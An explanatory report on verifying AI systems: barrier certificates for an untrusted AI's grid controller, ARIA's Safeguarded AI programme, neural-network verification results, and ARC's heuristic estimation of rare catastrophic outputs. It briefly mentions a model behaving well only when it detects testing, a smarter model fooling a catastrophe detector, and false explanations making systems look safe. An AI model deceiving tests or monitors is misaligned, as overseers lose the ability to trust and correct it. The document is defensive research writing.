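Alternating current in Britain runs at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose that an AI-designed controller charges and discharges a large bank of batteries to keep it steady. Let x be the current deviation from 50 Hz. The world model gives the deviation one second later as

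x′ = x + u + d

where u is the batteries' correction and d is the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The model allows d to be anything from −0.05 to 0.05 Hz in any second, in any pattern. The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.5 Hz in either direction.

The untrusted AI proposes a small neural network that reads x and chooses u. The AI also supplies a barrier function, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

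- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or less now, it will still be zero or less a second later, whatever the disturbance.

To become unsafe, the system would have to go from a state where B is zero or less to one where B is positive. The last condition rules that out for every second, so the system stays safe forever.

The AI proposes B(x) = |x| − 0.2, which amounts to claiming that the deviation never exceeds 0.2 Hz. The operator confirms that the deviation starts within that range. An unsafe state has a deviation above 0.5 Hz, so B is positive there. The last condition holds if, whenever x is within 0.2 Hz of zero, the network's correction brings x + u within 0.15 Hz of zero, because a disturbance of 0.05 Hz then can't push the deviation past 0.2 Hz.

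To show this, the certificate divides the range from −0.2 to 0.2 into 40 slices and bounds the network's output on each. On the slice from 0.19 to 0.20, for example, u might lie between −0.11 and −0.09, which puts x + u between 0.08 and 0.11. Forty comparisons like this cover every pattern of demand that the model allows. The checker must also confirm the bounds on the network's output, which is manageable for a small network but much harder for a large one.

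Now suppose a large power station fails and d is −0.3, which the world model rules out. The monitor has the values of x, u and x′, so it can calculate d and detect that the model was wrong. It then hands control to the backup. The network had kept x + u within 0.15 Hz, so the deviation is at most 0.45 Hz and the grid is still safe.

The backup cancels the whole deviation every second by disconnecting customers or generators, so the next deviation equals the next disturbance. This is expensive, but it keeps the grid safe through any disturbance of up to 0.5 Hz. The network takes over again once the disturbances are back to normal and the deviation is within 0.2 Hz.

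The monitor can detect a disturbance only after it has happened. A disturbance of 0.4 Hz could take the deviation to 0.55 Hz before the backup acts, so the combined system can always absorb disturbances only up to 0.35 Hz. Its guarantee therefore depends on how rare larger disturbances are. Let M contain every model in which the chance of a larger disturbance in any second is at most one in a billion, whatever happened before. In each of these models, the chance of a violation within N seconds is at most N in a billion, so ε is about 1.8 in a million for half an hour and about 3% for a year.

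Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. A shorter period makes each proof easier and each ε smaller, but it doesn't reduce the risk over a year unless the repeated checks catch something. The figure of one in a billion also has to come from observation. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take about 95 years of records without a large disturbance, from a grid that didn't change over that time.

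### Learned certificates

A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, and nobody could write down a barrier function for it by hand. Ammann favours neural certificates for such cases in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026. A neural certificate is a second neural network that serves as B. Engineers train it on sample states until it seems to meet the conditions, and a verifier then looks for a state where it fails. They add each failure to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier proves that no failures remain. That proof has to cover both networks, the controller and its certificate.

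When disturbances are random, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a function whose average value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the system starts where B is 0.001, its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000, because a higher chance would push the average of B above 0.001. If the average never rises under any model in M, the bound holds for all of them, which is the guarantee in the formula.

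### ARIA's attempt to build it

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to put this design into practice. David Dalrymple, the joint first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its first director and published the original thesis in February 2024. One part would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, another would train AI to produce controllers with certificates, and a third would apply the results. The programme aimed to demonstrate the design in at least one field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

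An early revision relaxed the programme's standard for verification. Dalrymple had wanted sound bounds on the probability of harm, but the programme would now also accept estimates that become correct only in the limit, provided they included a search for worst cases. Such estimates are at level 7 on the verifier scale, just below what Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong.

The larger political aim was to change what governments and companies believed was possible, by demonstrating the approach on something like a power grid. Dalrymple modelled frontier AI as a game between two players, who could race ahead with unconstrained AI or agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In this model, agreeing becomes rational if the guaranteed route takes less than about 15 years and yields more than about 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. Dalrymple thought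 people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, and hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These numbers are guesses in a very simple model, but they explain why the demonstration mattered so much.

ARIA's call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning part. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on technical questions and up to 40 on the organisation. ARIA was worried about misuse, since a method that makes AI reliably meet any specification would work just as well for a harmful one.

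ARIA never made the award and spent the £18 million on the tools instead. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Mainstream models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the award was meant to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

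The agency then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems, such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. But ARIA had planned them on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that assumption proved false.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026. The original thesis expressed hope for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become "less likely", and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

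These decisions are weak evidence about whether the design would work, because ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had tried to carry it out. They are stronger evidence against the political plan. A gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI whose developer doesn't use one, and developers who skip it can release sooner. Rapid progress in AI has made proofs easier to find but left less time to persuade everyone to require them.

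The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The proof would cover the software that keeps attackers away from the grid's controls, not an AI that balances the grid.

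This kind of guarantee is much easier to specify, though Ammann acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still "genuinely hard". As AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to spend more of their effort checking the specification and assumptions. The May 2026 thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as targets for when the tools are more mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

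## How large a neural network can be verified from its weights?

The grid controller's certificate needed bounds on the output of a small neural network. In the standard form of this task, a verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, and checks whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the grid controller, X was a slice of frequency deviations, such as 0.19 to 0.20 Hz, and Y was a range of battery corrections. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs only slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or it runs out of time.

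### Bounds and cases

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Everything else in such a network can be multiplication by weights and addition. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. y could reach 2 only if both differences equaled 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other, but interval bounds don't account for that relationship.

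Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, the first ReLU gives 0 and y is x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1.

Linear bounds can sometimes do this without splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1.

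Some verifiers track these dependencies with zonotopes, shapes that describe each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. Addition and multiplication by weights lose no accuracy, and neither does a ReLU whose input can't change sign, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains. For other ReLUs, the verifier enlarges the shape to contain every possible output. If the enlarged shape lies within Y, so do the true outputs.

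Now change the second ReLU, so that y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The true maximum is still 1 and interval bounds still give 2. The two lines now add up to x₁ + 0.5, which only shows that y is at most 1.5. Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting:

1. The verifier computes linear bounds. If they are tight enough, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU and splits on the sign of its input.
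3. It repeats the process within each case that remains unproved.

In this example, the verifier might first split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the first ReLU gives 0, and the line for the second gives at most 1. If it is positive or zero, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1, and both new cases give at most 1. The verifier therefore needs only three of the four possible cases.

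If k ReLUs can each be either active or inactive, a verifier may have to check 2ᵏ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A verifier is therefore practical only if its bounds are tight enough to make most of the case splits unnecessary.

### The worst case

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

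One of those problems is a type of logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up such expressions for all the clauses and use a few more ReLUs to detect inputs other than 0 and 1. An input that makes every clause hold then solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle fast.

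Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, in which case no verifier can be fast on every network. A counterexample is short evidence that a network is unsafe, but safety can be harder to prove. Unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most specialists doubt, some safe networks have no proof certificate that a checker could verify quickly, so even a cleverer AI couldn't produce one.

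The theorem doesn't imply that the networks people want to verify are hard, and it doesn't set a size at which verification fails. The problem is decidable, because a ReLU network has finitely many cases and branch and bound could in principle check them all. In a 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 networks in a set built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### The 2026 competition

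That competition, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, runs each team's tool on the same problems, with time limits and hardware of equal cost. Its own report is Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

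| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control systems with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every certified state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable in a given range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
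| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions nearly respect the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
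| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network, and the winner proved all 18 properties specified for it. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. Some open-weight language models have more than a trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

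That ratio is a poor guide to the difficulty, which depends less on the number of weights than on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within X and how loose the bounds on the network's other operations are. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winner proved only 62% of their properties. A tiny change to a photograph probably leaves most of VGGNet16's ReLUs with inputs of a fixed sign, and those ReLUs add no difficulty for the verifier.

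The success rates also depend on how the problems were chosen. The 100-object problems leave out images that a basic method could already verify, which lowers the rate. Other problems were easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never splits into cases, solved 1,551 of the 3,373.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of small photographs in ten categories. One was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that no such change would alter the correct label. For a network trained to withstand 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. Widening the 2-level network made it slightly more accurate but harder to verify. The share of images on which the verifier reached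 its 1,000-second limit rose from 7% to 14%.

Most users would also have to trust the verifiers' results without checking them, because the competition doesn't require proof certificates. The organisers describe making them mandatory as a longer-term goal. For now, they usually discover that a tool has wrongly reported a network as safe only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. They recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner.

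A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result is hard to interpret because the people who set the problems had removed the images with known counterexamples. A tool that always answered "safe" would probably have got the same score, and ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere.

Vibecheck came second with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Certificates would let users rely on its results without having to trust the AI-written code.

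### Transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text with an operation called attention. Each token is represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each token, the network multiplies vectors together to score how relevant every other token is. It then turns these scores into weights using exponentials and division, and uses the weights to average the other tokens' vectors.

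Attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU network because its scores and vectors both depend on the uncertain input, so it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. A ReLU layer multiplies them only by fixed weights. Splitting also helps less with attention. Once a split fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, the verifier can replace the ReLU with an exact straight line, but an exponential is curved on any range, so each split only improves the approximation. The competition's vision transformers are simplified, with two or three layers each and an easier normalisation step, and they label only 60% to 62% of images correctly.

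With text, it is also hard to choose X. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers usually consider synonyms or paraphrases. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible versions, there are about 95 trillion sentences. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, deal with this by enclosing the vectors for each word and its synonyms in one continuous shape. Together, the shapes cover all the sentences at once, but they also contain vectors that represent no word, and the verifier has to prove the property for those too.

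Even that covers only rewordings of one sentence. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Most proofs also cover only a single pass through the network, whereas a response needs one pass for every token. If a verifier could show that, whatever the text so far, the next token has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the response harmful, then a 1,000-token response would have at most a 10% chance of being harmful. An agent that works for days produces far more tokens, and it also reads web pages and files that the specification's writers didn't know about.

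Finally, many verifiers ignore rounding, whose effect can depend on the order of operations. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed for this with a small tolerance, so a proof of safety and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. In 2026 they checked inputs exactly and fixed the version of the software that runs the networks, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. Language models do far more arithmetic, often at low precision. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one ranks first, and that may change every later token.

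### Certificates for language models

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It identifies scaling to large models as a persistent gap and treats language models as a topic for future research. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 produce certificates for language models, but they certify very different things.

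*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to ordinary verification, with a test on the whole of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million weights. Each certificate states that, for one prompt, the model's top-ranked token will stay first if the numbers representing the prompt change by up to 0.002. The method certified 20 of 50 samples. Certifying some prompts through 12 layers of attention is a real advance on the competition's tiny transformers, but a change of 0.002 is much too small to turn one word into another.

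These certificates are also not quite proofs, because they rely on error estimates, which the method multiplies by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at the same radius, but some certificates in the researchers' tests were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the wrong ones they had found. That is good evidence for the factor of 2, but testing can't rule out wrong certificates in cases the researchers didn't test.

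Ladner and Althoff obtained sound bounds on single layers of language models. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, whose few active features have readable labels such as "pathogen". The bounds limit how far the stand-in's output can differ from the real layer's, over a set of inputs based on a sentence and its rewordings. They don't directly constrain what the model writes. The stand-in and the real layer often agreed poorly, especially in later layers. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the certified gap by about 90% for one middle layer.

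Ladner and Althoff hope to combine proofs about individual layers into a proof about a whole model. Each layer's possible outputs would have to fit inside the set of inputs verified for the next layer. At that middle layer of GPT-2, the verified set was about five times too small.

A better verifier might close that gap, but it couldn't prove a false claim. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time. In those cases the prediction isn't stable, so the developer would have to change the model before any verifier could prove that it was.

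*BlockCert* (2025) uses "certificate" more loosely. It replaces blocks of a transformer with simpler approximations and records their errors on a chosen set of prompts. A machine can check the record and confirm which files it refers to, but the measured errors don't bound the errors on any other prompt.

Statistical certificates do not use the network's internals. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing random prompts. The user writes a program that generates prompts, and Lumos draws independent samples from it. Another program marks each response as a pass or a fail, and a standard formula turns the number of passes into a range for the true pass rate.

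In one experiment, Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, had to say whether a right turn was possible in simulated road scenes where the correct answer was always yes. In heavy rain, it was right in 6% of 200 samples, so the certificate bounds its true accuracy between 3% and 10%, with 95% confidence. In clear weather, the range was 78% to 88%. Chaudhary and colleagues call the failure in rain a critical safety risk, though wrongly refusing to turn is mostly an inconvenience. More worryingly, another model, Llava, correctly judged whether to stop in only 19% to 30% of clear-weather scenes, and it described one road with a barrier across it as clear.

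These ranges apply to scenes from that simulator, in the proportions that the program specifies. They can also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER, which computes exact bounds on the probability of a bad response to one prompt, and tested Qwen-3 with prompts designed to extract private email addresses. Averaged over ten tests, the chance of a leak was between 24% and 48%. When they instead sampled one response per prompt at the model's default settings, the range was 1% to 6%. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which cover only some of the responses the model could give. Someone who changes those settings may therefore see leaks much more often than sampling at the defaults would suggest.

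Randomised smoothing, an older statistical method, gives some protection against deliberate changes. Instead of using a classifier's answer directly, the user adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p of coming up on a noisy copy, where p is above one half. Then no change to the input of length less than

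r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and r is about 1.2. The method works on networks of any size because it needs only their answers. However, the user has to estimate p from samples, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong, and every answer requires many runs of the network. The guarantee also covers the vote and not the original network. For text, researchers usually delete or mask random words instead of adding noise, and the guarantee then covers changes to a limited number of words.

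Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for real language models. They say that methods based on weights are too slow and imprecise, and that outsiders can't see the weights of most frontier models anyway. They also think some failures are inevitable with so many possible prompts, so it is better to measure how often they happen. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a chatbot. But 200 samples with no failures would support an upper limit of only about 1.5% on the failure rate, and that limit wouldn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't pick prompts at random.

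### Stability and safety

Most properties that people have proved about larger networks concern stability under small changes to the input. A stable network can still give wrong or harmful answers. For example, a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly stable, and a language model that explained how to make a nerve agent however the user phrased the request would also be very stable.

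Stability proofs also cover only inputs close to particular examples. Ideally, X would contain every input the system might realistically receive, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no exact definition. Researchers instead draw a small region around each example in a data set. In use, the system will soon receive an input outside all of those regions, such as an image from a car's camera or an unusual request from a user.

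The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much a proof can leave out. They are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a separate two-layer network sorts those numbers into two classes. The verifier examines only the two-layer network, so the proof doesn't cover the language model. X is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and a collection of its paraphrases, so a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside it. Even so, the winner found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes, though some of the counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no sentence produces.

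Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that an AGI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. X would have to include every prompt and everything else the system might read while it works, and Y would have to separate harmful sequences of actions from harmless ones. None of the certificates for language models comes close to covering such an X and Y.

The proofs closest to what the advocates want are about small controllers. One property of the collision-avoidance networks is that they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property directly concerns dangerous behaviour and covers a whole range of speeds and distances. The control systems with safety certificates go further, since the verifier has to check a barrier condition like the grid controller's over an entire region of states. But the collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs,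 and the control systems have two to six. Engineers could write down X and Y for them because each number has a definite physical meaning.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' gatekeeper design, the powerful AI doesn't need to be verified from its weights if it only designs a small controller, which existing tools can often verify. The paper that proposed the sentence-classifier problems similarly suggests using small verified networks to filter what reaches a larger model. Neither approach would show that a general-purpose model is safe to talk to or to use as an agent. For that, a verifier would need far tighter bounds on large transformers, perhaps guided by knowledge of how a particular network works, and someone would still have to write the specification.

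## Can understanding how a network works make proofs shorter, or replace them?

The verifiers in the 2026 competition worked from a network's weights without an explanation of how those weights produce its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that explanation by looking inside a trained network for the steps that lead to its answers. A proof could then follow those steps, as the speed limiter's proof followed its code, and might need far fewer cases.

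### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, while the smallest GPT-2 is about 15,000 times larger. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks got 99.92% of sequences right on average.

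There are only about 17 million possible sequences, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. But this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence would multiply the work by more than 64.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks do. A number's attention score rises steadily with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. In the sequence 5, 17, 40, 12, the 40 gets roughly two trillion times the weight of the 17. A sequence like 5, 39, 40, 12 is harder, because the 40 gets only 3.4 times the weight of the 39.

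Because attention takes a weighted average, it is possible to prove that the network is right about a sequence by checking simpler ones. For example, if the network is right about every sequence that ends in 12, has 40 as its largest number and otherwise contains only 5s, and about every such sequence with 17s in place of the 5s, then it must also be right about 5, 17, 40, 12. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which takes about 34 million operations, or four million times fewer than running every sequence.

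Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of a still shorter proof. In each, a theorem shows that a certain program takes the weights of any network of this design and outputs a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the number of operations is a fair measure of the proof's length.

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
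|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers at once | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for worst cases that contradict each other | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replace one part of the network with a crude approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

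The first large reduction in proof length lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the proved accuracy by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the interpretation more closely. So understanding a network makes proofs shorter, and understanding it better makes the short proofs more informative.

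Even the 95.3% proof would be of little use for the kind of safety claim Russell has in mind. It shows that the network fails on at most 4.7% of sequences, but the true figure is about 0.08%. A proof that loses this much accuracy can't distinguish a system that fails once in 100 million uses from one that fails once in 25.

### Small errors that add up

The interpretation of these networks was very good. In the part that sets the attention scores, the main pattern (larger numbers get more attention) was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But a proof also has to account for everything the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this by giving the unexplained parts whatever values would most reduce the network's performance, which they call a pessimal ablation.

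Worst-case limits on error become far too loose when several approximations follow one another. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its main pattern plus a small leftover. Nobody knew how the leftovers interact, so the researchers had to assume that they reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof showed nothing useful about accuracy.

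If 10,000 errors are each 0.01 in size, their sum could be as large as 100, but if their signs are random, it is usually around 1. A proof must allow for 100 unless someone can show why the signs don't agree. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, the problem would get worse in networks with many layers. They left larger models, and the other types of layer in ordinary transformers, to future work.

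*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade interpretations of a network. A more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This use is sensible and doesn't require proving a frontier model safe.

### Estimates from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest getting round the problem of accumulating errors by replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their project, has made this its main line of research. It is seeking heuristic estimates of a network's behaviour, which researchers derive from the network's structure and can revise later. A heuristic estimate for the 10,000 errors would treat their signs as independent and come to about 1. It would be wrong if the signs all agreed, but there would presumably be a reason for that, and someone who found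 it could correct the estimate.

ARC most wants to estimate the probability that a model does something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that marks each model output as catastrophic or not. This might be a team of language models that investigates each output, though ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool the detector. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs with no output marked catastrophic aren't enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

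Knowing how a network works can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the way the model works makes them independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs.

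ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. The main rule is never to assume that a network's behaviour on unseen inputs resembles its behaviour on the inputs already tried. Suppose the outputs are 0 or 1, a rough analysis has predicted an average of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 inputs as 1 but keeps predicting 0 for all the others until it has a reason, based on the network's structure, to change that prediction. This seemingly perverse rule is meant for a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

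In 2025 ARC adopted a standard for judging its methods, the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output from N random runs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The principle holds that, for every network design, some mechanistic estimator can match or beat that error in about the same computing time if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

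The principle is a conjecture. ARC asks only that a method match sampling, because some behaviour has no deeper explanation than chance. If a network's output depends on 1,024 effectively random values, any method has to look at many of them. Trained networks have much more structure, so ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained ones.

### Results on random networks

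By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random vector satisfies a list of random inequalities. Its main result since then is about plain networks with random weights, which developers start from before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it on any input.

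The method works forward one layer at a time, summarizing how each layer's values are distributed. For example, we can add a second layer, z = ReLU(y − 2), to the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and draw both inputs independently from a standard bell curve. Standard formulas give y a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.85. If y followed a bell curve with those values, the average of z would be 0.068. But y is never negative and has a long upper tail. Correcting for that skew raises the estimate to 0.102, close to the true average of 0.1005.

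Cumulants are a series of statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first three are the mean, the variance and a measure of skew. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related quantities, so the distribution of its input is close to a bell curve, and a few cumulants capture nearly all of the difference. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate but takes longer.

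Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n, the number of neurons in each layer. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and their method takes n/ε². The theorem assumes that the network uses polynomials in place of ReLUs. They tested the method on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 330,000 weights in all. It beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of 10 million, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, though, because nobody had optimised the code for hardware.

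The advantage was larger for rare outputs. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method used about as much arithmetic as running N samples, and it sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N to within 30%. At that ratio, the arithmetic for a million samples would be enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 100 million, the number in Russell's limit. A 30% error would hardly matter there. But these networks were untrained, and the rare events were just unusually large outputs.

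ARC has also worked on estimating the probability of rare outputs from trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes methods that used the internals of small language models. These methods beat plain sampling but not a deliberate search for inputs that trigger the rare output, which is closer to what an attacker would do.

Depth is another difficulty. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest cumulant they track. In June 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve on their methods and said it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries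 tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase the organisers changed to 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. That reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in Wu and colleagues' main test, and if K is 3 it lowers the conjectured limit on the error by a factor of 512. The first phase shows that nobody had yet found the algorithm ARC expects for deep networks, even random ones, though it doesn't refute ARC's expectation that the best possible algorithm avoids sampling.

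### What an estimate gives up

The validity of a proof certificate doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a gatekeeper can accept one from an untrusted AI. Heuristic estimates lack this protection because ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives, and a false explanation could make a system look safer than it is. The user therefore has to trust the process that produced the explanation.

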